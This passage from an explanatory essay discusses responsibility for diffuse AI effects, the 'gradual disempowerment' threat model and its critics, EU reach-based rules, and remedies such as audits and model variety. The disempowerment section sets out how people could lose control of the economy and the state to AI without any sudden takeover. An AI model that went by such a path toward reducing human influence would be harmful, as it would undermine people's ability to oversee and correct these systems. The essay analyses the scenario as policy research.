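Still, the company has little hold over any one chatbot user, who, unlike a slave, can leave in a minute. Its hold is stronger over a job applicant who meets the same software at every firm, or over a public whose members can't opt out of what their neighbours read. Pettit's objection also applies to popular newspapers and textbook publishers, so it needs some measure of how much power is too much. And because it concerns power that somebody could use, it hardly applies to a bias that arises by accident and that nobody could steer.

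Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, wrote about injustice that nobody directs. Her example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and can't find an affordable one close enough to work. The landlords and agents she meets treat her decently and break no rules. Young held that everyone who takes part in the processes that produce such an injustice shares responsibility for changing them, and that people with more power or privilege bear more of that responsibility. On this account, people who benefit from AI have their own duty to help change any such processes it is part of.

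This fits hiring, where reasonable decisions by many firms could shut someone out of most jobs, but not a narrower range of short stories, which puts nobody at a serious disadvantage. It is also unclear what one user should do, since switching to another chatbot would change nothing measurable. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why someone whose act makes no difference should even count as part of the group that does the harm. She proposes that an act can help to bring about a result without by itself making the difference, a view she discusses in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023). Young gave a more political answer, that people should press together for different rules. Such a campaign needs supporters even if it could manage without any particular one.

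The political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished guilt, which is always personal, from political responsibility, which people have for things they did not do because they belong to a group, such as a nation, that they can't simply leave. Citizens are therefore politically responsible for the systems their governments permit and buy, but an app's users are not such a group, because they can leave it. This argument does not give developers a duty, but Arendt's warning that where all are guilty, nobody is, applies to them. If it were ignored, a company could spread the blame for a design over everyone who clicked on it.

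Goodin gives the best reason for a developer to examine its own product, and Pettit gives the best reason for someone else to check the developer. Neither reason entitles the developer to decide what is good for its users. For example, an adult who learns that a chatbot flatters people may reasonably go on enjoying it.

### Losing influence without any system misbehaving

A developer can at least change its own product. It would be worse if each system did what its owner wanted but nobody could change their combined effect. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in this way, without a sudden AI takeover.

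They think that people now keep these institutions working roughly in their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The institutions also need people's labour and thought, which is easy to overlook because it has always been the case. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the customer also has wages to spend. Pay for work makes up about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending is equal to about 70 percent.

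If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, this second form of influence weakens. Income no longer goes mainly to workers, so firms have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content. Strikes lose their force when an employer can replace strikers by running more copies of a program.

Competition drives the process, because firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that don't. People stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes them even easier to replace. The companies that gain can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, so protecting people through politics gets harder as their economic position worsens. In the milder version, people remain well off but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the severe version, they can't afford land, energy or food.

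This is closer to the thousand torturers than to the single developer, because each firm's decision has little effect and each can say that its rivals would go ahead anyway. Making every AI system obey its owner would not prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that the scenario leaves out resistance. It includes feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that slows things down, such as protest, new political movements or a change in what people think AI is for. Drawing on a history of military technology, Jedlička says that an invention makes new things possible but people decide whether to do them. Their response to AI depends on what they expect as well as on what AI does, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Serious conflict over AI may therefore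 come long before people lose their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and stop it. They argue that pressure in one area spreads to the others, so the means of resistance weaken too. Jedlička's objection shows that the outcome isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. Much depends on timing, because workers who organise while employers still need them have leverage that they would lack later.

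Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reply in a 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology". They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. New AI methods may appear quickly, but organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to remain in control and more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI.

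The point about speed does not refute the argument, since a gradual loss of influence can also take decades. The point about control is more serious. Kulveit and colleagues assume that firms gain by removing people from decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that badly supervised systems are bad for business. Both could be right in different fields. A hospital that lets an unsupervised system operate on patients could be ruined, but a firm that lets one buy its advertising may save money. Researchers could compare firms that drop human approval with similar firms that keep it to see which do better.

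Oil states offer a rough comparison for the claim about taxes. Many governments that live on oil revenue give their citizens little say. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. This suggests that a state's need for its citizens' taxes matters, but that institutions built beforehand can survive without it. But Norway's oil industry never replaced most of the country's workers, so the comparison covers only part of the mechanism.

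None of the seven cases shows people losing influence on this scale. Narayanan and Kapoor take concentration of power and erosion of trust seriously, and think that if AI is a normal technology, such risks matter more relative to sudden catastrophes. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about where present trends lead.

### European rules based on reach

Lawsuits are poorly suited to small effects on many people. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes several reasons from an earlier paper on AI and harm to society. People may not know that a company is using AI. If they know, their loss may seem too small to justify the cost of a challenge. The harm to society may appear only years later, when it is hard to trace to a particular system. Two European laws therefore put duties on companies before harm occurs, and both refer to reach.

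The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the European Union, about a tenth of the population. The companies that run them must assess systemic risks "stemming from the design or functioning of their service and its related systems", so they must look for risks even if nobody misuses the service and nothing breaks. These risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate, children and people's mental well-being. The companies must also take reasonable steps to reduce them.

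A service that reaches 45 million users has the duties only if the European Commission designates it, and they begin four months after the Commission notifies the company.

ChatGPT is hard to classify under this law. The Act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, but most conversations with a chatbot are private. ChatGPT can also search the web, which makes it partly a search engine. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that this search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold, and the Commission said it was assessing whether to designate the service. If the duties that come with designation covered only web searches, they would not apply to a conversation about a care home in which ChatGPT looked nothing up.

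The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates the models behind such products. It defines systemic risk partly by models "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach". The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can designate other models as having systemic risk on grounds that include reach, and the Act presumes a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. Since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

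Under the Digital Services Act, the first test is the number of people reached, while under the AI Act it is mainly the amount of computation. A modest model that finishes sentences for half of Europe could fall below the AI Act's computing threshold and also outside the strictest part of the Digital Services Act, because it is a feature of an email program. Counting users is also a crude test of importance, since a program that every hospital in a small country relies on may matter more than a photo app with 50 million users.

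### Comparing remedies

The proposed remedies differ in how much users must do. Some work only if the user responds, which is a weakness when the problem is that people don't notice the effects.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Helps a user who does nothing? | Changes the effect on society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company, then each user | No | Only if many users respond |
| Designs that people notice | The company, then each user | Partly | Only if many users respond |
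| Variety among models | Several companies, or a regulator | Partly | Yes, if the models err in different directions |
| Independent audit | An auditor, then the company or regulator | Yes, if it leads to a change | Yes, if it leads to a change |
| Right to refuse | Each user | No | Only if many refuse |

Disclosure looks weakest as protection for individuals, since even people warned about a slanted writing assistant shifted their opinions. But airlines noticed bias in booking screens that passengers missed, and a published account of how a system ranks or advises could similarly help journalists and competitors spot bias that users miss.

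Susser's suggestion that interfaces should sometimes be less smooth would require a little less of people. A chatbot could ask what someone is inclined to do before giving advice, or show two replies that start from different concerns. People may get used to these interruptions, as they did with cookie notices, which they now click away unread. A company that slows its product down may also lose users to one that doesn't, so a regulator might have to require the change of every company.

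Variety among advisers can reduce the combined effect of their biases even if nobody notices those biases. In the earlier example, 100 million people face the same choice, and a single adviser with a bias of one percentage point moves a million choices in one direction. If ten equally popular advisers had independent biases of that size, the typical net shift would be about 316,000 choices. But if the biases had a correlation of 0.5 because the developers used similar data, the shift would still be about 740,000. Having ten brands therefore doesn't guarantee variety. Where models do differ, combining them can also improve decisions, as in hiring.

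An audit can detect effects too small for any user to notice. Comparing about 39,000 people who use one version of a product with as many who use another would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point in an evenly split choice. For a product with 100 million users, that is less than 0.1 percent of them. The Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest services and gives approved researchers a way to access their data. However, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit checks whether the company has met its legal duties, which doesn't require such an experiment.

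Auditors also need something to compare a system with. Since no ranking is neutral, they can only report how far two designs differ in their effects and leave the company, its users or a regulator to decide which effects are acceptable. The other remedies depend on this information, because without it a regulator can't tell whether ten models lean the same way or whether a pause in the conversation changes anyone's decision.

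Giving people a right to refuse AI respects those who want to do without it. The largest platforms in the EU must offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. But the experiment on X suggested that refusing does not undo earlier effects, and refusing doesn't protect anyone from what other people write after reading their own ranked feeds. Pettit would still value the right, because a company has less power over people who can leave it.

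The right to refuse is worth little without an alternative. For example, an applicant who refuses automated screening needs an employer with time to read applications. Keeping such alternatives open costs money, especially when few people use them, and the people who refuse can't pay for them alone.
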